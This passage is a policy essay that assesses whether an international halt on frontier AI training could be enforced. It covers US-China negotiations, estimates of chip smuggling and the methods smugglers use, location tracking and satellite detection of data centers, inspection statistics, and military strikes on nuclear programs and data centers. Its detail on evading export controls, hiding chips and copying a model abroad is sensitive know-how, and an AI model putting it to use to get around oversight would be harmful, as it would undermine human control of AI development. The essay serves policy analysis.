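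The reader concluded that this kind of regulation would slow algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of two. The figure is a guess, but the story describes a more likely failure than a secret bunker. In it, nobody openly breaks the deal, everyone can see the relevant facts, and destroying the chips would never make sense.

Some people sympathetic to the plan would therefore limit chips and let algorithms improve. One person who had worked on the scenario for months thought that limiting chips alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Larsen agrees that a version of Plan A that mainly limits computing power would be easier to enforce and would avoid Davidson's problem. This version would also be much closer to a halt.

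### Whether both governments would want it

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and previously worked for the British government, called the plan deeply naive about politics. He thought the group's case for Chinese participation amounted to claiming that the plan fixes everything. He also found it unclear what would happen to Taiwan. He doubted that the Chinese state would let the public see what its regulators were doing and why, which Plan A requires. He added that the inspections would catch governments that broke the deal but not governments that abused the powers it gave them. This is a version of the surveillance objection to MIRI's treaties.

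*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that China would agree because its present position is terrible. China has far fewer chips than the United States and is likely to lose the race, so the group thinks an enforced tie would be an improvement. It expects Chinese leaders to see this as AI gets more capable and the United States stays ahead. On domestic powers, the group replied that the US government can already see into data centers and block model releases at will, and that under Plan A the public could at least watch it doing so.

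Another reader argued that Plan A might make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer while reducing the power of Xi Jinping and his circle, who would be the ones signing it. AI Futures Project responded that if the United States won the race, those leaders could lose all their power and perhaps their lives. But it also said that China's government, like the American government, currently sees AI only as an important economic and military technology. Leaders who see it that way have no reason to fear losing power to an American superintelligence, or to accept foreign inspectors to prevent one.

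The better the deal looks for China, the harder it is for Washington to accept. The United States would give up its lead, accept parity, and publish the methods of its most valuable companies. When several readers doubted that companies or governments would agree to this, the group said that a more limited form of disclosure would be enough. That makes the plan easier for American companies to accept, but it also gives China less, because published algorithms are one of the main ways for Chinese companies to catch up. The scenario begins after the two governments have settled these terms.

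Plan S would be simpler to negotiate. One reader described its rule as not training new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it is a good idea, while Plan A needs regulators to judge repeatedly exactly how much progress is safe. One of the scenario's authors agreed that the first phase of Plan S would be harder to get wrong. But Plan S offers AI companies nothing, and the podcast retelling suggests that their opposition could block it before it started.

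### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Months after the scenario came out, following a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is some progress, since MIRI recommends direct lines between senior officials as an early step toward a treaty, but neither government will learn from it where the other's chips are.

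On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord was a smaller step than its name suggests, because its commitments are voluntary and the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Plan A also includes auditors, but they answer to both governments, whereas an American company that hires its own auditor gives Beijing no new reason to trust it.

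Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails," without saying what these were. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

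Plan A needs the same two governments to exchange lists of their chips, admit each other's inspectors and stop all training by the end of 2029. The interview with Kokotajlo puts the odds that they will adopt it at 5 to 20 percent, and the Shenzhen talks give little reason to raise that estimate. Even the promise that Bessent described would not limit chips or training runs, so both governments could keep it fully, with a human approving every military decision, and still race each other to superintelligence.

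## Can hidden chips be found? Evidence from smuggling and arms inspections

Every plan for a halt depends on finding chips that people want to hide. No government has built an international chip registry. The closest real test is the export controls that the United States has used since October 2022 to try to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. Enforcing them is easier than running a registry, because officials only have to establish that a chip is not in one particular country.

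### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of it.

Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the same quantity from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it listed cases from indictments and news reports, ranging from a college student with six A100s to employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of which involve Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false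 and chips that may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 530,000 from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side.

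The weakest input is the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch AI guesses about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The implied total is eight times larger at the low end of that range than at the high end. Two other groups have published estimates of a similar size, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the estimates were independent. One group started from the other's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the same model.

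Even so, the alleged cases alone total nearly three times the 100,000 H100s that Scher and colleagues thought had probably reached China. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. Scott Alexander expected governments to trace all but 1.5 percent of existing chips under Plan A, so smugglers may have moved twice that share into a single country.

### How smugglers get past the checks

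Chip smugglers use simple methods. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes sellers who buy through overseas shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys. To move more chips, smugglers can set up a working cloud company in a third country. The company buys servers directly from the manufacturer, runs some of them and ships the rest to China.

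Inspections have not always helped. One broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company, and the order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 among the smuggled chips. Inspectors can confirm where chips are on the day they visit, but the owner can move them afterward.

The Megaspeed case is the closest to a registry audit. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. MIRI's inspectors would make the same comparison between sales records and a physical count. Here it exposed a gap of about 50,000 chips but did not show where they were. They might be in China or in a warehouse elsewhere, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

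Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that smugglers were getting the company's best chips into China. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he also said he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centers. Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. MIRI's online treaty would give a suspected member 24 hours to grant access, but the strongest sanction Nvidia had as a supplier was to stop selling.

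*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. If he is right, a chip maker can follow the rules and still lose track of its products, which is worse for a registry than a violation would be.

The United States has not tried very hard, though. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases, while the agency responsible for the controls had about $55 million a year for enforcement. Governments that feared extinction would presumably spend more, and might do much better.

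### Location checks in law and practice

One proposed remedy is to check a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Chips that regularly reply this quickly to servers in Malaysia cannot be in Beijing.

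The Chip Security Act would require checks of some kind on advanced chips sent abroad. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* on December 4, 2026, that the act and two related bills had cleared the last obstacle to being added to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The act was not yet law. The version that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets officials choose on-site audits instead of signals. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls only for "periodic" audits. Owners who know when auditors are coming can move the evidence beforehand.

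The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Faisal reports that at the end of November Nvidia announced it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track processors for government audits. This gives Foster's account some support, but nobody knows yet how many diverted chips the software will detect.

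Even a perfect tracker could not show why a chip had stopped responding or where it was now. The chip may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken or unplugged.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Chinese companies can generally rent chips in other countries without breaking US export rules, and a tracker would show those chips where they are supposed to be. Epoch AI leaves this rented capacity out of its estimate. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts it at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

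### What 660,000 chips could do

At half of peak speed, 660,000 H100-equivalents perform

660,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 3.3 × 10^20

operations per second. In one place, they could reach 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's drafts would allow anyone, in 51 minutes. They could repeat Grok 4's training in less than 18 days. They also exceed the 500,000 that AI Futures Project gave the covert project in its model.

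The smuggled chips are scattered, however. Smugglers sold them over several years, often a few hundred at a time, to buyers who mostly have no connection with each other. To train one model together, the buyers would have to keep exchanging updates to its weights over the internet. For a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit link inside a data center can send that in 4 seconds, but a 1-gigabit internet connection needs 27 minutes. If training took 100,000 updates, sending them over the slower connection would take about five years. Developers can make sites exchange updates less often, but 660,000 scattered chips are still far less useful for training a model than the same number in one building.

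Scattering protects much less against small violations. When CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces, the sellers of complete servers who reported their stock had an average of about 1,200 controlled chips each. CNAS warns that these figures are patchy and probably unreliable. If they are roughly right and the chips were H100s, a seller with the average stock could reach 10^24 FLOP in 20 days without connecting to any other seller's chips.

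No broker could assemble hundreds of thousands of the scattered chips, but a government could do so by buying or requisitioning them.

### Why a treaty would be different

The United States enforces its chip controls against the wishes of China, where the smuggled chips end up. China does not forbid their sale, so sellers advertise them openly. American officials cannot raid a shop in Shenzhen or make its owner name the customers. When Congress moved to add the chip bills to the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

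If China wanted the treaty to work, its police could close the marketplaces, seize the sellers' records and trace the chips to their buyers. Owners would also have less reason to hide their chips, because they could keep many of them by declaring them and accepting monitoring. The smuggling figures are therefore a poor guide to how many chips private owners could hide from a government that was looking for them.

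The smuggling estimates are a better guide to what a government could hide. A covert Chinese project would want chips that no American record connects with the state, and smugglers have already supplied many of these. Suppose China joined a treaty and declared 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, a number within Epoch AI's range. China might have declared everything, or it might still be hiding 260,000 chips or even 1.2 million, and the United States could not tell which from the smuggling evidence. That evidence would also become scarcer if China cooperated. Epoch AI and CNAS both relied on sellers who talked to reporters or advertised online, and fewer would do so once China made the trade a serious crime.

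### What satellites can see

A covert project that gathered its chips in one place would be much easier to find. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on and around each building and estimated how much heat they could remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity is a good guide to how much power the chips can use. Four buildings together could support about 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

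The images also helped show which buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, cooling fans had colored ghosts, which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the image. Nearly identical buildings in another part of the campus had far fewer cooling units, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably held no powerful AI chips. This is encouraging for inspectors, because anyone who secretly filled an ordinary data center with AI chips would have to add cooling equipment that might be visible in satellite images.

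The images did not show the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred their number from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between a sale and installation. They arrived at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. This estimate assumes that the buildings contain Huawei's chips. If they held smuggled Nvidia chips, which do more work for the same power, the true figure could be considerably higher. The images also cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Finding this campus was a weak test of detection because Huawei had published documents about it.

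The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring AI agreements. That seems about right. A site with all 660,000 smuggled chips would have eight times Horinger's estimated capacity and would be very hard to disguise. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 chips, but a site that size would take more than three years to repeat Grok 4's training. A cheater would therefore have to risk being seen to match the frontier quickly, but not to commit a smaller violation.

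### Three inspections or seven

Inspectors who find no violations must judge whether any remain hidden. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

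Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and every additional visit gave another opportunity for spying. The two sides had other differences as well, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections, and both countries kept testing underground for decades.

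A little arithmetic shows why searching harder does not settle the matter. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China has a hidden cluster, and let *d* be the chance that a year of searching would find it if it existed. After *n* years in which inspectors find nothing, the remaining chance that it exists is

0.2 × (1 − *d*)^*n* / (0.2 × (1 − *d*)^*n* + 0.8).

If *d* is 80 percent, one clean year reduces the suspicion to about 5 percent. If *d* is 25 percent, the same year reduces it only to 16 percent, and reaching 5 percent takes more than five clean years. Nobody would know *d*, just as nobody knows what share of chip smuggling has been discovered. An American senator who opposed the treaty could assume the low figure and a supporter could assume the high one, and a clean report would not show which of them was right.

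Daley expects more inspections to create a new difficulty, because records that prove how a chip was used may also expose a company's training methods or a military program. As AI gets better at analyzing such records, inspectors will catch more cheating from the same data but also work out more secrets, which gives the inspected country more reason to restrict access. Restricted access leaves more uncertainty, which opponents at home can use to demand still more inspections.

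Daley therefore considers a weaker bargain, in which states only warn each other of large training runs. Warnings alone would not be enough for a halt, which also could not easily copy the compromise in the 1963 test ban. An equivalent compromise would cover large data centers but exempt small clusters and research. The test ban was still worth having because it sharply reduced radioactive fallout, but a single exempt project could make a halt fail.

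### Chips made in China

Smuggling matters less as China makes more of its own chips. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to the estimates Cottier and Bye use. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, those chips equal about 690,000 H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. American sales records and Nvidia's tracking software do not cover any of these Huawei chips.

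Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up. Its main constraint is the specialized memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects this shortage to ease by 2028, but expects the lower performance of Huawei's chips to hold it back more by then. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

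Huawei already makes enough chips to supply a large covert project. A coalition without China could no longer cut off the supply, as it might have done when TSMC made nearly all AI chips. If China joined, Huawei's production would be easier to control than smuggled chips, because inspectors could watch the factories. But China would also keep the sales records, so the United States would need its own inspectors at the factories to know that nobody had set chips aside.

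Tighter export controls may make such an agreement harder to reach. The MATCH Act, one of the bills attached to the defense bill, would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines. That would slow Huawei, but it would also give China a stronger reason to develop its own machines, which no foreign government could later withhold.

For now, other countries cannot easily buy chips from Huawei, which shelved its global rollout in September 2026 because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A halt could change that, because Chinese companies that could no longer train bigger models would probably need fewer new chips. Huawei could then sell the spare chips to a holdout unless the treaty also controlled its exports.

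## Does bombing stop a determined state? Evidence from strikes on nuclear programs

Most halt plans keep force as a last resort and cite past strikes on nuclear programs as precedents. Yudkowsky pointed to Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the website for his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025. These attacks show that governments will sometimes bomb a program they fear, but they are weaker evidence that bombing ends such a program.

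### Osirak, 1981

Osirak was a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israeli F-16s destroyed it on June 7, 1981, before it had started up. Israel's case rested largely on what it thought Saddam Hussein intended. The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* recounts that Prime Minister Menachem Begin took Saddam's public calls to destroy the Jewish state seriously. The evidence from the site was weaker. According to USC Dornsife, France had promised to shut the reactor down if it detected any attempt to use it for weapons. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate.

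Defenders of the Osirak strike say it bought time. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years, and The Jerusalem Post argues that the gain lasted until the Gulf War in January 1991. Critics say it backfired. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that Iraq had no covert weapons program until the attack triggered one. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the Duelfer Report, the American study of Iraq's weapons done after the 2003 invasion, which similarly found that losing the reactor pushed Iraq toward secret uranium enrichment by the mid-1980s.

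Braut-Hegghammer, more careful than some who cite her, found mixed effects, because the attack also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. A 2006 essay in The National Interest, quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011), disputes even that benefit. It argues that getting a bomb out of Osirak would also have taken years, because Iraq would have had to build and run another plant to extract plutonium.

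A strike like this gains time only if the new route adds more work than the angry government's extra money and staff can offset. Historians can estimate both, but they can't observe what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. Iraq's defeat in 1991, and the inspectors it then had to admit, stopped the secret program. The essay suggests that if Saddam had waited another year to invade Kuwait, he might have had a nuclear weapon by then. Part of the delay credited to Israel's strike therefore came from Saddam's decision to invade when he did.

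### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israel bombed an undeclared building in Syria's eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. This time the attacker had good evidence, including photographs from inside the building. American intelligence agencies were confident that it was a reactor built with North Korean help. They had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium, and President George W. Bush declined to attack. Israel attacked alone and did not acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, so Bashar al-Assad did not have to respond to a public humiliation. Syria did not retaliate. It leveled the site and never fully answered the IAEA's questions, according to the Associated Press's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

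The answers came only after rebels overthrew Assad. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) describes a confidential IAEA report confirming that the building was a reactor under construction. At a connected site, inspectors found about 73 metric tons of uranium metal, 55 of them already in fuel rods. The Associated Press adds that the IAEA linked another location to plans for reprocessing, the step that extracts plutonium. These findings suggest that the Americans had been too cautious.

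Of all these strikes, this one comes closest to an unqualified success. It came before the reactor had made any plutonium, and the hidden fuel was of little use without a reactor. But Syria also depended on a foreign builder, and from 2011 a civil war made rebuilding very unlikely, so it is hard to say how long the bombing alone would have delayed the program. Outsiders could not confirm what Israel had destroyed until 19 years later, after a change of government.

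### Iran since June 2025

Iran had a much larger program and the knowledge to rebuild it. Israel began bombing on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Both countries argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program. But Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent purity, a short step from the 90 percent used in weapons.

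Inspectors had been visiting Iran's declared plants until the bombing. On June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first. They still did not know the plant's exact location 17 months later, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

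An early American defense intelligence assessment, leaked and described by Fortune (2025), found that Iran's centrifuges were largely intact and that it had moved some enriched uranium before the American strikes. At Fordow, an enrichment plant deep under a mountain, 30,000-pound bombs had collapsed the entrance without destroying the underground halls. Later estimates were more encouraging. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported in May 2026 that American agencies had put Iran's breakout time at three to six months before the strikes and nine months to a year afterward. By those estimates, the strikes added three to nine months.

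Iran responded to the 2025 strikes by firing missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar and suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It later agreed to restore inspections but canceled the agreement ten weeks later, in November. In February 2026, Iran called normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under the threat of further attack, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

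The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and Iran choked off the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Slattery and colleagues found that two months into this war, the estimate of Iran's breakout time had not changed. American aircraft had mostly hit conventional military targets, and few nuclear targets remained within reach of bombs. In October, 16 months after the first strikes, Vice President JD Vance was still demanding that Iran make a "meaningful" cut in its capacity to enrich uranium.

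The biggest uncertainty is the uranium itself. Iran had about 441 kilograms at up to 60 percent purity when the bombing started, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believes that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan, but cannot check. Murphy reported in November that the only inspections in the previous three months were at an undamaged power station (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On December 5, CIA director John Ratcliffe said that American intelligence knew exactly what Iran was doing (i24NEWS, *CIA chief*, 2026). He may be right, but other governments have to take his word for it, which would be a poor basis for a treaty whose members must agree on the facts.

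Losing the inspectors matters because breakout time starts only when a government decides to build the weapon. What protects everyone else is the time left after they notice:

response time = breakout time − detection time.

At the midpoints of the American estimates, a dash for the bomb would have taken Iran 4.5 months before the strikes and would take 10.5 months after them. If inspectors would have noticed a dash within two weeks, other governments had four months to respond before the strikes. They now have more than four months only if their spies would notice within six and a half months. That seems likely if Ratcliffe's confidence is justified, but much less likely if Iran has a small plant in a tunnel nobody is watching.

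Some experts think the setback was larger than these estimates imply. According to *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai believes the strikes delayed the program significantly, though he warns that Iran can rebuild. Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and the former inspector David Albright told Slattery and colleagues that the killings destroyed know-how even if knowledge survived. Iran still has no known bomb, and it has less reason than before to disclose how close it is to building one.

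### North Korea and the time to strike

In 1994 the Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon. It held back largely because North Korean artillery could have killed enormous numbers of people in and around Seoul. American intelligence agencies also thought North Korea might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, which a strike on the reactor would not have destroyed.

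The two governments negotiated a freeze instead. It kept Yongbyon from producing plutonium for about eight years, much longer than the 2025 strikes set Iran back. But the Bush administration accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and the freeze collapsed in 2002. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites since.

People who favor early strikes are partly right to see North Korea as a warning against waiting, since a coalition that delays may find that it can no longer attack the target without intolerable consequences. But North Korea deterred the United States with conventional artillery years before it tested a nuclear bomb. Some states may never have been safe to strike, and a well-armed holdout could be in that position before it buys its first AI chip.

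The cases also suggest that an early strike does more physical damage but has to rely on weaker evidence. Syria lost nearly everything that mattered because its reactor had not yet run, while Iran had been enriching uranium for years and kept what it had produced. Israel also struck Osirak early, when Iraq's nuclear effort was "both directionless and disorganized," according to a study quoted by USC Dornsife and based partly on interviews with the program's scientists. Bombing a state that is undecided about building a weapon can lead it to decide to build one. Osirak is therefore an awkward precedent for Yudkowsky's plan to hit a cluster while it is still under construction.

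### Iran's drones and Amazon's data centers

Until 2026 there was little evidence of what happens when an army attacks a data center. On March 1, a day after the war began, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). These were probably the first wartime attacks on data centers.

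Much of the harm came from disruption to things the buildings depend on, such as power. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). About 60 cloud services went down in the region, 404 Media found. Drone activity disrupted Bahrain again in late March, and another strike in early April left several groups of data centers in what Amazon called a "hard down" status, according to Tom's Hardware. Sites in both countries were still partly working. At the end of April, Amazon still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

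The attacks did much less harm to customers who could move their work elsewhere. EnterpriseAM, a business news service that was also affected, reported that the ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat were soon running again. Many customers had moved their work to Amazon sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM did the same and restored some missing data by hand from its own computers. The app of ADCB, a large bank, was still down. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud and has not disclosed whether the strikes affected it.

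A handful of cheap drones can therefore shut down much of a region's cloud for months without flattening the buildings. Training should be even easier to interrupt than ordinary cloud services, because thousands of chips have to work together. But Amazon's sites were commercial buildings whose owner had not prepared for war, and nobody was trying to destroy every processor. Amazon's customers recovered by using other people's data centers, but coalition members could keep the holdout from doing the same by refusing to rent it chips.

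### How far data centers resemble nuclear sites

A big data center is easier to find than a centrifuge plant because it needs so much power and cooling. Burying the chips, as Iran buried its centrifuges at Fordow, would protect them from most bombs, but power lines and cooling equipment would still have to reach the surface. An attacker willing to strike those every few months could keep the site idle.

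A data center's purpose is harder to determine from outside than a nuclear site's. Uranium enriched to 60 percent has few civilian uses, so its purity is a warning sign. AI chips provide no such sign, and one site may both train models and serve customers. The strikes in the Gulf interrupted banking, payments and food delivery, and a coalition that bombed a mixed-use site would also disrupt services for people who had nothing to do with the project. But bombing a data center would not risk releasing radiation, which makes it less frightening and perhaps more tempting than bombing a nuclear site.

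A holdout would struggle to rebuild after a strike if the coalition controlled the supply of chips. Iran can make its own centrifuges, in workshops the IAEA has not had access to since February 2021, but most countries cannot make AI chips at all. Iraq replaced its bombed reactor with a larger secret effort, but a holdout that lost its chips could not make up for them just by hiring more scientists. Larsen estimates that research runs six times slower on a tenth of the computing power, which gives a rough idea of how much the loss would slow a holdout down. The difficulty of replacing chips is probably the best argument that airstrikes would work better against AI than they have against nuclear programs. It doesn't apply to China, where Huawei could supply replacements.

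A finished AI model would be harder for the coalition to contain than enriched uranium, because its owner can copy it any number of times. Iran's missing uranium is dangerous, but the supply is limited, and each bomb uses some of it up. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which an ordinary 1-gigabit connection can send abroad in about four and a half hours. If the coalition bombed the data center the next morning, it would destroy only one of the copies.

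An unfinished model is less of a problem. Developers regularly save their progress, so a holdout could resume training elsewhere, but it would still need chips to finish. If a run has *L* days left and a fraction *f* of the computing power survives, the remaining time becomes

*L* / *f*.

Suppose the coalition destroys a cluster of 100,000 H100s with 60 days of training left, and the holdout has another 10,000 hidden elsewhere. With a tenth of the capacity, the holdout would need 600 days to finish. The strike would therefore delay the model by about a year and a half, longer than the attacks on Iran delayed its program by American estimates. A strike the day after training ends would not delay that model at all, because the hidden chips would be enough to run it. The saved model file is like Syria's fuel rods before training ends and like Iran's uranium afterward, except that nobody can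 count the copies.

### Whether self-defense could justify it

On a strict reading, the UN Charter allows self-defense only when an armed attack occurs. The Security Council took a similar view of Osirak in 1981, when all its members, including the United States, voted to condemn the strike as a clear violation of the Charter. Resolutions of the IAEA's member states also treat any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility as a violation of international law, and the agency's director general repeated this on the day Israel attacked Iran. No such resolution protects data centers, but the Charter's general ban on force covers them.

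The broader reading of self-defense lets a state act first. Its classic statement comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s that the need must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time to deliberate. Some governments now argue that an attack can count as imminent when waiting would mean losing the last chance to stop it. A coalition could make the same argument about a training run that was about to produce a superintelligence, since it might be unable to defend itself afterward.

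Even on that reading, self-defense requires that someone be about to attack. A holdout that hoped to get rich from AI would be endangering other countries through recklessness, and the law of self-defense was not written to cover accidents. The coalition would have to argue that the superintelligence itself was the coming attack, or that the holdout meant to use it as a weapon. A strike would also have to satisfy the laws of war. These protect civilian buildings unless they contribute effectively to military action, so they might protect a data center that mostly runs banks and delivery apps.

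The strict reading fits the Charter's text and the 1981 vote better. The broader one is most persuasive in the last days of a training run, when the danger is closest and spies have had the most time to gather evidence. But by then, one engineer with a fast connection may be only hours from copying the model to somewhere bombs can't reach.
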